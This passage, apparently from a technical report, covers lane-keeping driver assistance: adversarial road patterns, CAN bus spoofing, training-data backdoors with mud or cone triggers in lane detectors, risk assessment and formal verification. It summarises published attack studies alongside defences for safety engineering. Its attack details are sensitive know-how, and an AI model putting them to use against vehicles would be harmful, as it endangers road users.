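These figures are too imprecise to rank the protections. Each was tested in about 120 simulations, so sampling error alone is roughly nine percentage points in either direction. The figures show more clearly that even the best combination failed in almost half the cases.

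A faster driver reaction made a larger difference. The driver alone prevented 77.5 percent of the accidents with a reaction time of one second, but only 40 percent with 3.5 seconds. With the driver, the command limits and ordinary emergency braking all active, the share of accidents prevented fell from 47 to 18 percent when road friction dropped to a quarter of normal, as on ice.

Emergency braking probably helped because every scenario included a slower vehicle ahead. The car sometimes braked for that vehicle and stopped before leaving its lane. On an empty road the car would have nothing to brake for, and Sato and colleagues designed their attack for roads without a vehicle close ahead. The 40 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the situation they studied.

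Protections can also interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues attacked both the steering and the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, the driver alone prevented 69 percent of accidents. Adding command limits and emergency braking reduced this to 50 to 52 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the braking system, which had priority over the driver. But the driver with command limits and no emergency braking prevented only 38 percent, so braking cannot be the whole explanation.

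The simulated driver followed fixed rules and always responded. Real drivers vary more, and the distraction studies described earlier suggest that some would respond much later or not at all.

### How serious the threat is

The table compares the tests by whether a camera saw the attack and what kind of vehicle moved.

| Test | Did a real camera see the attack? | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla stickers and projections, as described by Sato and Chen | Yes | A production car with its maker's software |
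| Scale model (Sato and colleagues) | Yes | Nothing |
| Camry (Sato and colleagues) | No | A production car running openpilot |
| Safety interventions (Chen and colleagues) | No | A simulated car running openpilot |
| Projected lines (Nguyen and colleagues) | Yes | A small robot car |
| Steering attack (*Beyond Crash*) | Yes | A test vehicle running a self-driving model |

Only the Tesla tests combined a real camera, a full-size car and a carmaker's software, and they are several years old. They show that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would work on current cars.

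An attacker who does not know a car's software could design a pattern for one lane detector and hope it works on others. Sato and Chen found that it often does. White-box patches made for one of their four detectors moved the simulated car in 48 to 95 percent of cases when another detector was in control. But all four were trained on the same highway images, so they may be more alike than competing carmakers' products. Even between versions of openpilot, Sato and colleagues measured an average transfer rate of 63 percent. A software update could therefore make a pattern less effective, but it would not be a reliable defence.

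In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that objects placed on the road to mislead the camera are costly to make, may break traffic laws, and are easy to find and remove. Attacks that use projections or shadows depend on the time of day or the weather.

Anyone able to work unobserved on a road could endanger traffic more simply by leaving an obstacle there, which would threaten every car and require no knowledge of software. A misleading pattern is mainly useful to someone who wants to affect particular cars or hide the cause of a crash. Widespread attacks are therefore less likely than the high success rates suggest, but a targeted attack remains plausible.

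These costs may fall as the technology changes. Lou and colleagues attacked systems that use several cameras to map the road while driving, a method used in more automated cars. Their attacks made up to 44 percent of the targeted routes unreachable on the map, and worked in five real locations with a test vehicle. The systems made similar mistakes without any attack. One mapped 60 of 100 forks, merges and other asymmetric scenes as symmetrical, and another did so for about a third of them.

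Ordinary features of the road can mislead lane detectors too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested seven detectors on simulated scenes with shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic that hid the markings. Accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points for shadows. In one simulation, tyre marks led openpilot into a wall.

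A small drop in accuracy can accompany a large change in driving. Zhang and colleagues put one of the detectors on a small robot car, which completed 32 of 40 runs on a model road without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. The researchers tested no production cars, and they chose scenes that were likely to mislead, so these figures don't show how often a normal shadow would mislead a detector. But drivers meet shadows and tyre marks every day, and these are probably a greater danger to most drivers than a deliberate attack.

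None of these studies reports a malicious attack on a car in ordinary traffic, but they were experiments and did not search crash records, so they don't rule one out. A real attack could also be hard to recognise, because the pattern might be gone before investigators arrived and the crash could be blamed on worn markings or an inattentive driver.

Some defences would help against both deliberate and accidental patterns. One is to compare the detected lane with a detailed map, although errors in the car's estimated position could cause false alarms. Sato and colleagues considered this more practical than simple image filters. They tried five filters, and at settings that left normal driving unharmed, the attack still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. Another defence is to train detectors on difficult examples. When Zhang and colleagues did this, two detectors regained an average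 of 4.2 of the roughly five points of accuracy they had lost on misleading scenes. The gain could be smaller against an attacker who designs a new pattern after the training.

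## Attacks through the vehicle's network, software and training data

An attacker with access to a car's computer network can send false messages on the CAN bus. These can change the lane position that the controller receives or the steering request that it sends, without misleading the camera. Attackers can also corrupt the images that engineers use to train lane-detection software.

### Why control units accept false messages

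When Bosch released CAN in 1986 to reduce the wiring between control units, cars had no connection to outside networks. Every unit on the bus receives every message. Each message has a label showing what it contains, such as a steering request, but nothing that proves who sent it. Normally only one unit uses a given label, but classic CAN does not enforce this. If a compromised unit sends a correctly formatted steering request, the power steering cannot distinguish it from a real one. Classic CAN also does not check how old a message is, so units may accept a copy of an old one, as *Deterministic Runtime-Adaptive CAN Routing Diversity for Replay Attack Mitigation* (2026) points out.

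The attacker must first reach the bus, either physically or through a unit with an outside connection. In 2015, security researchers interfered with a Jeep Cherokee's driving functions through its infotainment system. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

In a later demonstration, the security company PCAutomotive remotely turned the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, even while the car was moving, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes one of the flaws, which let anyone who already controlled the main infotainment computer send arbitrary messages on the connected CAN bus. SecurityWeek gives no vehicle speed or steering angle, so its report does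 not show whether the researchers could have forced the car out of its lane at motorway speed.

*Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Gothenburg traced more than a third of connected-car software flaws to external apps, websites and cloud services. A flaw in an app may expose only the owner's data, so this share does not measure the danger to steering.

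### What the defences can stop

With message authentication, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ or the counter is out of date. AUTOSAR, the carmakers' software partnership, has standardised this method as Secure Onboard Communication.

A classic CAN message holds at most 64 bits of data. AUTOSAR suggests using 24 of them for the authentication code, which leaves 40 for everything else, according to *SoK*, a review of 150 papers on CAN security (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025). A random guess at a 24-bit code succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. A single correct guess would barely move the car if the steering unit limits how fast its torque can change.

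Designers may give one key to all the units that need to read the same message, but a compromised unit with that key can impersonate any of the others. One remedy is a central monitor that shares a different key with each unit. This does not help if the attacker controls the lane-keeping module, because the module's false requests then carry a valid authentication code.

A gateway divides the car's network into parts and passes only permitted messages between them. It can stop an infotainment system from sending steering requests, but not a compromised unit on the same part of the network as the steering. The gateway is also a computer that an attacker may try to compromise.

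Intrusion detection systems look for messages that arrive at unusual times, have the wrong electrical characteristics or contain implausible values. Most react only after a false message is on the bus. Some can cancel the message before other units accept it, but a false alarm would then cancel a genuine message. A plausibility check that compares a steering request with the car's speed and the detected lane could catch a false request even if it has a valid code. But Serag and colleagues consider it difficult to model a whole vehicle well enough to recognise every false value.

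The steering unit can apply the torque and steering-rate limits described earlier to every request, whoever sent it. At high speed, it can also refuse the large steering angles needed for parking. These limits give the driver time to react, but a car can still reach the lane marking in about a second, as the previous section showed.

Attackers may also block genuine messages. If this stops lane centring in a bend, the driver may have little more than a second to take over. Serag and colleagues found that 88 of 107 papers on defences dealt mainly with preventing false or altered messages, and only 5 with keeping the network available. One defence is to disconnect the attacking unit, but this may be dangerous if the unit also controls the brakes or steering.

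Replacing classic CAN with its faster successor, CAN XL, would not remove these problems. CAN XL retains every known weakness in the older rules for sending messages and handling errors, and adds seven new flaws, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026). The researchers confirmed the flaws on commercial hardware. An attacker must already control one computer on the network to exploit them. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so its designers still have time to change the standard.

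### Lane-keeping control with false inputs

In 2023, researchers working with the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng Motor measured what happens when a lane-keeping controller receives false data. They connected a real control unit through real CAN wiring to a computer that simulated the car, road and sensors. They ran 128 tests, altering the controller's inputs in three ways:

- False data injection added an error to a signal or multiplied it by a wrong factor.
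- Denial of service froze a signal at its last value.
- Replay supplied old measurements in place of current ones.

The researchers scored lane tracking, comfort and stability. The comfort scores used sideways acceleration, and the stability score was the highest yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis). One of the tracking scores was the root mean square of the error:

E = √[(1/T) ∫ (y − y_ref)² dt]

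Here y is the sideways offset at a point ahead of the car, y_ref is the intended offset and T is the length of the period, 12 seconds. Squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones.

The table summarises the results for the three signals that the researchers analysed in most detail.

| Altered signal | Lane tracking | Comfort | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from the lane centre | Large effect, greatest when the signal froze | Worse with false data, but hardly changed by frozen or old data | Worse with noise or a fading oscillation, but little changed by a constant error |
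| Yaw rate | Clear effect, except from old data | Worse with some kinds of false data | Worse with a constant error, but little changed by noise |
| Sideways acceleration | Little effect | Largest effect | Little effect |

Freezing the offset harmed lane tracking the most because the controller no longer received updates on the error it was supposed to correct. It had almost no effect on comfort, so a driver might not feel that anything was wrong. The system usually recovered within three seconds after an attack ended, but a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 90 m in that time.

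The scores do not show whether the car left its lane. If the offset is 1 m for one second and zero for the other 11, E is √(1/12), or about 0.29 m. A steady offset of 0.29 m gives the same score. The example car from the opening section has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it would cross the marking in the first case but not in the second.

The results also depend on the simulated vehicle and on the controller, which the researchers designed themselves and kept basic. They left out additional safety functions, partly because of confidentiality agreements, so a production system might detect some of these errors. Their published steering formula uses speed, offset and heading error, but not yaw rate or sideways acceleration. Attacks on those two signals may therefore have acted through software the researchers did not describe, or the scores may have included the falsified readings. The finding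 about the offset is more convincing because the formula uses that signal directly.

### Backdoors in training data

A lane-detection network learns from road images in which people or software have marked the lanes. In a data-poisoning attack, somebody alters some of these images and their labels before training. This can create a backdoor, which means the network works normally until a particular object, called a trigger, appears in view. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists data poisoning as one of eight types of attack on vehicle vision.

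Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, assumed that the attacker could change the training data and knew which detection model the victim would use. They altered a tenth of the images with triggers that looked ordinary, such as mud or a traffic cone. The trigger could make the network miss the lanes or detect them as shifted sideways or rotated.

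The table shows results for mud triggers. Success is the share of lanes that vanished or, for shifts and rotations, the share of lane points that appeared in the intended false position. The highway average excludes rotation.

| Detector | Accuracy on normal city images, before and after poisoning | Average success on city images | Average success on highway images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% → 74.2% | 76.4% | 90.8% |
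| ADNet | 85.5% → 82.4% | 66.5% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 69.8% → 68.8% | 70.7% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 79.0% → 77.4% | 73.4% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on normal images fell by at most about three percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the backdoor. In physical tests at four closed-road sites, with 100 images of real cones taken by day and night, the success rate for shifted lanes was 57 percent. Liao and colleagues measured the detector's output without a steering controller, so they did not test whether a steady shift would pull a lane-centring car to one side, though it probably would.

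Defences helped only partly. Further training on clean images reduced the attack's success rate for shifted lanes on LaneATT from 74 to 64 percent. Removing most of the units in one layer of the network reduced it to 16 percent, but accuracy on normal images fell to 21 percent, too low for the detector to be useful. Qwen2.5-VL, a general image-and-language model, flagged only 6 percent of the images with cone triggers and 3 percent of those with mud.

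The attack requires much more access than placing an object on the road. An outsider would struggle to alter a carmaker's private data, but an employee or a labelling contractor might be able to. Carmakers can reduce this risk by recording where each image came from and who changed it. They can also have a second team label a sample independently, although this might miss some poisoned images.

### Threat analysis and risk assessment

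ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers should decide which attacks to guard against. They first identify assets, which are parts of the system or data that need protection, and consider what harm compromising them could cause. They then trace the ways an attacker could cause that harm and rate how feasible each is. The table applies this process to lane keeping, with illustrative ratings.

| Step | Example |
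|---|---|
| Asset | The steering request, which must be genuine and unaltered |
| Damage scenario | The car leaves its lane at motorway speed and hits another vehicle |
| Impact | Severe, because people could die |
| Threat scenario | Somebody falsifies the steering request |
| Attack path | From an outside connection through the infotainment system and gateway to the steering network |
| Feasibility | Low |
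| Risk | 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Treatment | Reduce the risk with message authentication and a stricter gateway |

One way to rate feasibility is to estimate the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe impact has a risk of 2, 3, 4 or 5 when its feasibility is very low, low, medium or high, respectively. If authentication reduces the feasibility in this example from low to very low, the risk falls from 3 to 2. The impact remains severe because a successful attack would be just as harmful.

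Engineers can draw damage scenarios from the hazard analysis described earlier, which includes steering so much that the car leaves its lane. Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Report*, used safety results in this way for Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. They started from 4 hazards and 21 scenarios that could cause them, and their software found 246 attack paths. This approach covers every hazard on the safety team's list, but not any that the team missed.

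### Why feasibility is not a failure rate

ISO 26262 gives a target rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours, so a rate at that limit would produce about three such failures a year across the fleet. Engineers can estimate the rate from tests and field data, and the failures in different cars are largely independent.

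Attacks have no comparable rate. A vulnerability may cause no harm for years, then endanger every car with the same software once somebody learns to exploit it remotely. Past experience is therefore a poor basis for predicting future harm. Feasibility ratings describe the effort an attack needs, not how many attacks will occur.

Backup components also give less protection against an attacker than against random failures. If two independent sensors each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a journey, the chance that both fail is one in ten billion. But if both run the same vulnerable software, a single attack may compromise both. Using different hardware and software makes this less likely but costs more.

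The feasibility of an attack can also change after a car goes on sale. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) describes a talk on how AI may reduce the skill and money that attacks require, while also helping defenders find flaws and detect attacks. An attack path that engineers rated low in feasibility in 2022 may therefore need a higher rating in 2026, even if the car has not changed.

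### What the regulations require

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system covering their vehicles' development, production and use. They must assess and treat risks, including those from suppliers, test their protections and keep the assessment up to date. They must also monitor their vehicles for attacks and new vulnerabilities, respond within a reasonable time, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority checks the management system and each vehicle type's protections. The regulation lists threats and mitigations but sets no numerical limit on the probability of an attack.

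UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to track the software versions on their vehicles, protect updates against tampering and determine before each release whether the update affects an approved function. A change to lane-centring torque, for example, could affect the car's approval under Regulation 79. For wireless updates, the manufacturer must inform the user and ensure safe installation. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

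Both regulations entered into force in January 2021. In the European Union, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use the UN approval system, so its manufacturers need to meet these rules only for vehicles they sell in countries that do.

### The latest official advisory

As of early December 2026, no official advisory appears to cover a vulnerability in a lane-keeping function itself. The closest recent case concerns the Bendix EC80, a brake control unit for heavy trucks. *Bendix Updates EC80 Brake ECU* (gHale, 2026) reports a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers could disable functions including anti-lock braking, traction control and steering assist. *CVE-2026-67560* (INCIBE, 2026) rates one of the flaws 7.7 out of 10 for severity but does not specify whether "steering assist"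 means power steering or a driver-assistance function.

Bendix has released an update. The US trucking association NMFTA (2026), whose researcher found the flaws, reports that several earlier safety recalls of the EC80 also fixed security vulnerabilities. An owner who delayed one of those repairs because the safety defect seemed minor may therefore have left the truck open to attack.

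## What formal verification proves, and what has been proved about lane keeping

The safety goals in the hazard analysis apply to every drive, but engineers can test only some of the speeds, bends and starting positions that customers will meet. Formal verification is an attempt to cover them all. Engineers describe the system mathematically and prove, usually with a computer checking the steps, that the description meets a precisely stated requirement in every case it allows.

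### Models, specifications and proofs

The mathematical description is called a model. For lane keeping, it might consist of the two equations of motion from the opening section and a steering rule. The specification is the property to be proved, for example that the car's offset from the lane centre never exceeds 0.85 m. Assumptions, such as "the speed stays between 15 and 30 m/s" or "the measured offset is exact", limit the situations the model has to cover. A proof is a chain of logical steps from the model and the assumptions to the specification.

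A formal proof shows that a car meets the specification if it moves as the model describes and the assumptions hold. A single proof can cover infinitely many combinations of speed, offset and heading, but it does not apply to a car that violates any of the assumptions.

Unlike a proof, testing uses the real tyres, camera and steering motor, but it covers only the cases that engineers choose. The Vilnius tests also showed that success in one run does not guarantee success in the next. Engineers can run far more cases in simulation than on a track, but simulation still covers only the cases they choose and, like a proof, depends on a model.

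A verification method is sound if it never passes a model that can violate the specification. An unsound method can therefore give false assurance. A method is complete if it can prove every specification that is true of the model, so an incomplete one can fail to prove that a safe design is safe. Engineers usually insist on soundness and accept some incompleteness.

Reachability analysis can be sound but incomplete. It calculates every state the car could reach from a set of starting states, then checks whether any of them is unsafe. Suppose a car starts within 0.1 m of the lane centre, with a heading error of up to 0.01 radians, and drives straight on at 30 m/s for one second. It ends within 0.4 m of the centre. The exact set of final offsets and headings forms a slanted shape. With more variables, such shapes become hard to calculate, so programs enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes.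 If the box contains no unsafe state, the car is safe. If it does contain one, the car may still be safe, because the box includes states that the car cannot reach.

### Finding a safe set by hand

To prove that a car stays in its lane forever, engineers look for an invariant set, a set of states that the car never leaves once it is inside. The proof is complete if the car starts in the set and every state in the set has the car within its lane.

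The example car has 0.85 m of room on each side, but the set of all states with an offset of at most 0.85 m is not invariant. A car that is at 0.85 m and pointing outwards will cross the marking however hard it steers, because its heading cannot change instantly.

The simple motion model shows how much room the car needs. Let y be its offset, h its outward heading error and k the greatest curvature at which it can steer back. On a straight road, while the car steers back at that curvature:

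dy/dt = vh

dh/dt = −vk

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dy/dh = −h/k. Adding up the drift while the heading error falls from h to zero gives

further drift = h²/(2k)

The speed v cancels out, but it still limits k. Under the UN limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration, k is about 0.006 per metre at 80 km/h and 0.0023 at 130 km/h. With a heading error of 0.05 radians (about three degrees), the car drifts a further 0.2 m at 80 km/h and 0.5 m at 130 km/h.

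The safe set must therefore shrink as the heading error grows. For a car pointing towards the nearer marking, the condition is

y + h²/(2k) ≤ 0.85

While the car steers back at curvature k, the left-hand side changes at the rate vh + (h/k)(−vk), which is zero. The sum never grows, so in the worst case the car ends up parallel to the road with its wheels just touching the marking. The same argument applies on the other side of the lane.

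| Outward heading error | Greatest safe offset at 80 km/h | Greatest safe offset at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| 0.02 radians | 0.82 m | 0.76 m |
| 0.05 radians | 0.64 m | 0.31 m |

This proof is complete, but its model of the car is very simple. It assumes that the controller receives the exact offset and heading and reacts at once, and that the car reaches full curvature immediately. At 130 km/h and 0.05 radians, a delay of a tenth of a second adds another 0.18 m of drift. Bends also reduce the steering available for correction. In a bend of 1,000 m radius, the car needs a curvature of 0.001 per metre just to follow the road, which leaves 0.0013 per metre. A car pointing outwards by 0.05 radians would then drift 0.96 m, so it would leave the lane even if it started in the centre.

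### Barrier functions and a contract with cruise control

With more variables, engineers need a computer to find the safe set. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, did this for a car whose speed changes while it steers. Their model of the sideways motion includes tyre slip and has four variables, each with a limit:

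- offset from the lane centre, 0.9 m
- sideways velocity, 1 m/s
- heading error, 0.05 radians
- yaw rate, 0.3 radians per second

The steering angle can reach 0.06 radians, and the speed can range from 15 to 30 m/s. The road can turn at up to 0.1 radians per second, which at 30 m/s is a bend with a radius of 300 m.

A car can satisfy all four limits and still be about to break one, just as in the hand calculation. The researchers therefore looked for a smaller safe region within the limits. They described it with a barrier function B, which is positive inside the region and zero on its edge. (In the hand calculation, 0.85 − y − h²/(2k) plays this role.) At every state within the limits, some permitted steering angle must satisfy

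dB/dt ≥ −γB

where γ is a positive constant. Deep inside the region, B may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all, so the car never crosses.

The program searched for B among polynomials. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, so optimisation software can certify each condition by finding such a sum. The program alternated between finding a steering rule for the current region and enlarging the region under that rule. A failed search does not prove that no B exists, since B may need to be a more complicated polynomial.

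As the car drives, a short calculation checks whether the ordinary controller's steering request satisfies the barrier condition. If it does, the request goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the calculation substitutes the nearest steering angle that satisfies the condition. The ordinary controller can be one a carmaker already uses. Engineers call this approach correct by construction, because they build the controller from the conditions of the proof instead of checking a finished design.

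Cruise control complicates the proof because speed affects how the car steers, and turning slightly affects its speed. Xu and colleagues dealt with this through a contract between the two functions:

| Function | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Speed stays between 15 and 30 m/s | All four sideways limits hold |
| Cruise control | Sideways velocity times yaw rate stays within 0.3 m/s² | Speed stays between 15 and 30 m/s |

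Each function's guarantee holds for as long as the other's does, so if both functions start within their limits, neither can be the first to fail. The reasoning is therefore not circular, although each guarantee depends on the other. Different suppliers could build the two functions, provided the carmaker sets the contract.

The theorem is that the car always stays within the sideways limits and at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. An offset of 0.9 m keeps a car 1.8 m wide just inside a 3.6 m lane. However, the proof assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than a quarter of gravitational acceleration, far gentler than an emergency stop. It also doesn't cover the speeds of stop-and-go traffic.

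A less obvious gap is that Xu and colleagues did not strictly limit sideways acceleration. They treated it as a comfort goal that could be overridden for safety, because a strict limit could have left the search without a solution. At 30 m/s, the permitted yaw rate corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 9 m/s², three times the UN limit. They also modelled tyre force as proportional to slip, which is accurate only in fairly gentle cornering. A manufacturer would need to add the stricter acceleration limit and search again, and the resulting safe region would probably be smaller.

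The researchers also ran the controller in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, on a road with abrupt changes in curvature, and the car stayed within every limit. This suggests that the simpler model used in the proof was good enough for that drive, but the proof does not cover CarSim's more detailed model. They had tried the algorithms on small robots but not on a full-sized car, and they left sensor errors and the validation of the model to later work.

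### Theorem proving for an in-lane driving feature

In theorem proving, a person supplies the key ideas of a proof, and a computer program breaks the claim into smaller ones and checks each step. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) uses KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as whether to brake.

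Their example is a feature that drives a car within its lane, without supervision, at up to 100 km/h. But the modelled car only speeds up and slows down along a line, so the proofs do not cover steering. The researchers left decisions that combine steering and braking to future work. Their results show how such a proof is built and how it can go wrong, but not that a car stays in its lane.

One controller does the ordinary driving and requests an acceleration. It can use any method, including machine learning. A much simpler safety controller passes the request on if it is safe and otherwise brakes as hard as it can. The specification is that the car never reaches or passes a critical position, such as a stop line, above a critical speed. If the car must stop and its greatest deceleration is b, it can still do so as long as

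distance left ≥ v²/(2b)

This has the same form as the drift calculation, with speed in place of heading error and braking in place of curvature.

The controller repeats its decision, so the proof works by induction. The condition on the distance must hold at the start, remain true after each round of deciding and moving, and imply the specification. The specification then holds after any number of rounds. Finding the right condition was a large part of the work, and Selvaraj and colleagues did it by hand. One proof covers many cars because the braking limit and the time between decisions are symbols rather than fixed numbers, and the requested acceleration can take any value within its bounds.

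The researchers proved five versions of the safety controller. In one of them, a natural-looking rule turned out to be unsafe. It estimated the distance needed if the car followed the requested acceleration a for the next interval T and then braked fully:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s, the request is to brake at 3 m/s², full braking is 5 m/s² and the interval is one second. The car stops after a third of a second, having travelled 0.17 m. But the formula applies the same deceleration for the whole second, as if the car then reversed, and gives a required distance of −0.1 m. If the stop line is 0.12 m ahead, the rule allows the request and the car crosses the line, although full braking would have stopped it in 0.10 m. The researchers corrected the rule by treating cars that stop within the interval as a separate case.

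They also found that they could prove the faulty rule if they changed the model to consider the car only at the end of each full interval. The proof would be valid, but it would miss the moment when the car crosses the line. A simulation that recorded the car's position once per interval could miss it too.

The assumptions in the proof became requirements for the rest of the car. The software that picks the critical position must do so while the car can still stop. The brakes must follow the request exactly, which real brakes do not quite do. The car must not roll backwards, so the operational design domain may have to exclude some steep and slippery roads. The team also used the prover to compare designs, and proved that the corrected rule never intervenes earlier than two of the alternatives, whatever the car's parameters. Simulation could have compared them only in selected scenarios.

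All this work takes place before the car is on the road. Reachability analysis can instead run while the car is driving, recalculating where it and other vehicles could go. Selvaraj and colleagues point out, however, that this places a heavy load on the car's computer.

### Model checking a lane-keeping design

A model checker is a program that examines every state a model can reach. If it finds a violation, it reports a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the violation. The main obstacle is that the number of states multiplies with each added component. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations.

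Tian, Shi and colleagues, in *A Timed Automata based Automatic Framework for Verifying STL Properties*, checked a lane-keeping design in Simulink, a graphical tool in which engineers build controllers from linked blocks. The design, from Simulink's maker MathWorks, had 516 blocks, of which 216 affected its behaviour. Their software translated those 216 into 14 timed automata (state diagrams with clocks) for the model checker UPPAAL. The researchers reported a time of 28.3 seconds for the lane-keeping model.

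They based their requirements on ISO 11270, the performance standard for lane-keeping assistance, and published two of them in full. Both printed formulas are much weaker than the requirements in words.

Under the first requirement, a warning must follow within three time units of the car reaching the warning line, and the system, if switched on, must intervene within two more. The formula requires this to be true only at some moment, not at every moment. It is automatically true whenever the car is well inside its lane, because no response is due then, so almost any system would pass.

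The second requirement is that the system adjusts the steering within 100 time units when a wheel comes too close to the line. The formula requires only that the steering angle be no greater than 0.5 at some point in that period. It does not include the car's position afterwards, so a car could satisfy it and still leave the lane.

Tian and colleagues varied the distance that counts as too close to the line. The property held at every reported distance from 0.37 m upwards and failed at 0.35 m and 0.25 m. They concluded that a car that close to the line cannot turn back in time, and a simulation at 0.25 m showed the car leaving its lane on a bend. The hand calculation makes their conclusion plausible, but the evidence for it is the simulation, which covered only one road.

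The translation is another weak point, because Simulink's behaviour is described only informally, so the team could not prove that the automata behave like the original design. Instead, they compared simulated values step by step. If this comparison missed an error in the translation, the model checker's results may be correct for the automata but not for the original design.

### Model checking BMW's fail-over logic

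*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers at BMW used model checking on a system that was already in road testing. The system is a highly automated car with two channels, each able to steer and brake. If one fails, software spread over several control units must switch to a working combination. The model covers which channel is in charge after a fault. It doesn't include the road or the vehicle's motion, so it can't show whether that channel keeps the car in its lane.

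The switching logic consists of seven linked state machines with a total of 30 states, which can combine in more than 6,000 ways. The engineers modelled failures of control units, power supplies and communication links, each of which could begin at any time within a set period. The specifications required, for example, that the right backup mode take over in time and that two modes never be active together. On an ordinary computer, checking 48 single faults took three and a half hours, and checking 2,256 ordered pairs of faults took seven days.

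The check found one sequence of events, unforeseen by the designers, in which a communication bus recovered at a particular moment and two operating modes could become active at once. Schmid and colleagues describe this failure as theoretical, but a tester would have been unlikely to reproduce the exact timing by chance. They argue that FMEA cannot handle the possible sequences of events, which can number in the billions.

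ISO 26262 also requires evidence that the verification software itself is reliable. The team planted errors in the model and confirmed that the tool detected them. An independent review then accepted that the work complied with the standard.

*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes the practical side of the project, using a somewhat different set of faults. Some full searches ran for hours without finishing or ran out of memory, so the team switched to bounded model checking, which examines every possible sequence up to a fixed length. They chose 70 steps of 10 milliseconds each, or 0.7 seconds. The 1,806 runs then took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores.

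A check bounded at 70 steps cannot detect an error that first appears at step 71. Fritzsch and colleagues reasoned that the system would have settled by then, since it starts up in 15 steps and must respond to each fault within a limited time. They did not calculate the bound that would have proved this, and they acknowledge that the result may be unsound.

Their model also updates all the control units simultaneously, whereas real units run in turn and exchange messages with varying delays. The check could therefore miss a fault that depends on the order of updates. The team tried a more realistic timing option, but it let units pause for unrealistically long periods and produced many false counterexamples. They recommend using formal verification alongside testing and simulation, not in place of them.

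### Barrier certificates from data

The methods so far need a description of how the system behaves. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, tried to do without one by working from samples of the system's movement. Their barrier certificate B is a score for each state. It is at most 1 wherever the car may start, at least λ wherever the car is unsafe, and rises by no more than c per step on average. The probability that the score reaches λ within H steps is then at most

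(1 + cH)/λ

In their lane-keeping example, the car travels at 5 m/s with its steering fixed at 5 degrees, so no controller is correcting its path. It starts within 0.5 m of the centre and counts as unsafe if it is more than 6 m away. The certificate covers three 0.1-second steps, during which the car travels 1.5 m. With c = 0.57 and λ = 14.04, the probability of failure is at most 0.19, which the researchers report as a safety probability of at least 80 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The confidence level means that if they repeated the procedure many times with new samples, at most one run in ten would produce a wrong bound.

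The true risk is almost zero, since a car cannot normally move 5.5 m sideways while travelling 1.5 m. The bound is loose partly because it must cover states between the samples and partly because the researchers restricted B to a simple polynomial. It also weakens with time and, with the same values of c and λ, guarantees nothing after 23 steps, or 2.3 seconds.

The method needs a great deal of data even for this. Salamati and colleagues used 6 million sampled states and specified 3,000 random trials for each. The resulting 18 billion trials, each a tenth of a second long, amount to about 57 years of driving, not counting the time needed to put the car in each starting state. In the example, the samples came from a simulated BMW 320i. Avoiding the equations is therefore an advantage mainly when engineers have a simulator they can run but not analyse.

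### Time horizon, realism and effort

| Study | What the result covers | Time horizon | Largest gap from a real car | Main human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Staying within 0.9 m of the lane centre | Unlimited | Exact sensing and simplified tyres | Designing the contract and setting up the search |
| Selvaraj and colleagues | Slowing or stopping in time | Unlimited | No steering | Finding the invariants |
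| Tian and colleagues | Responses near the lane marking | Responses within 100 time units | Unproved translation | Writing the requirements as formulas |
| Schmid and colleagues, Fritzsch and colleagues | Switching channels after a fault | 0.7 s in the version by Fritzsch and colleagues | No vehicle motion | Writing and revising the specifications |
| Salamati and colleagues | Staying within 6 m of the centre | 0.3 s | No steering controller | Choosing the form of B and the constants |

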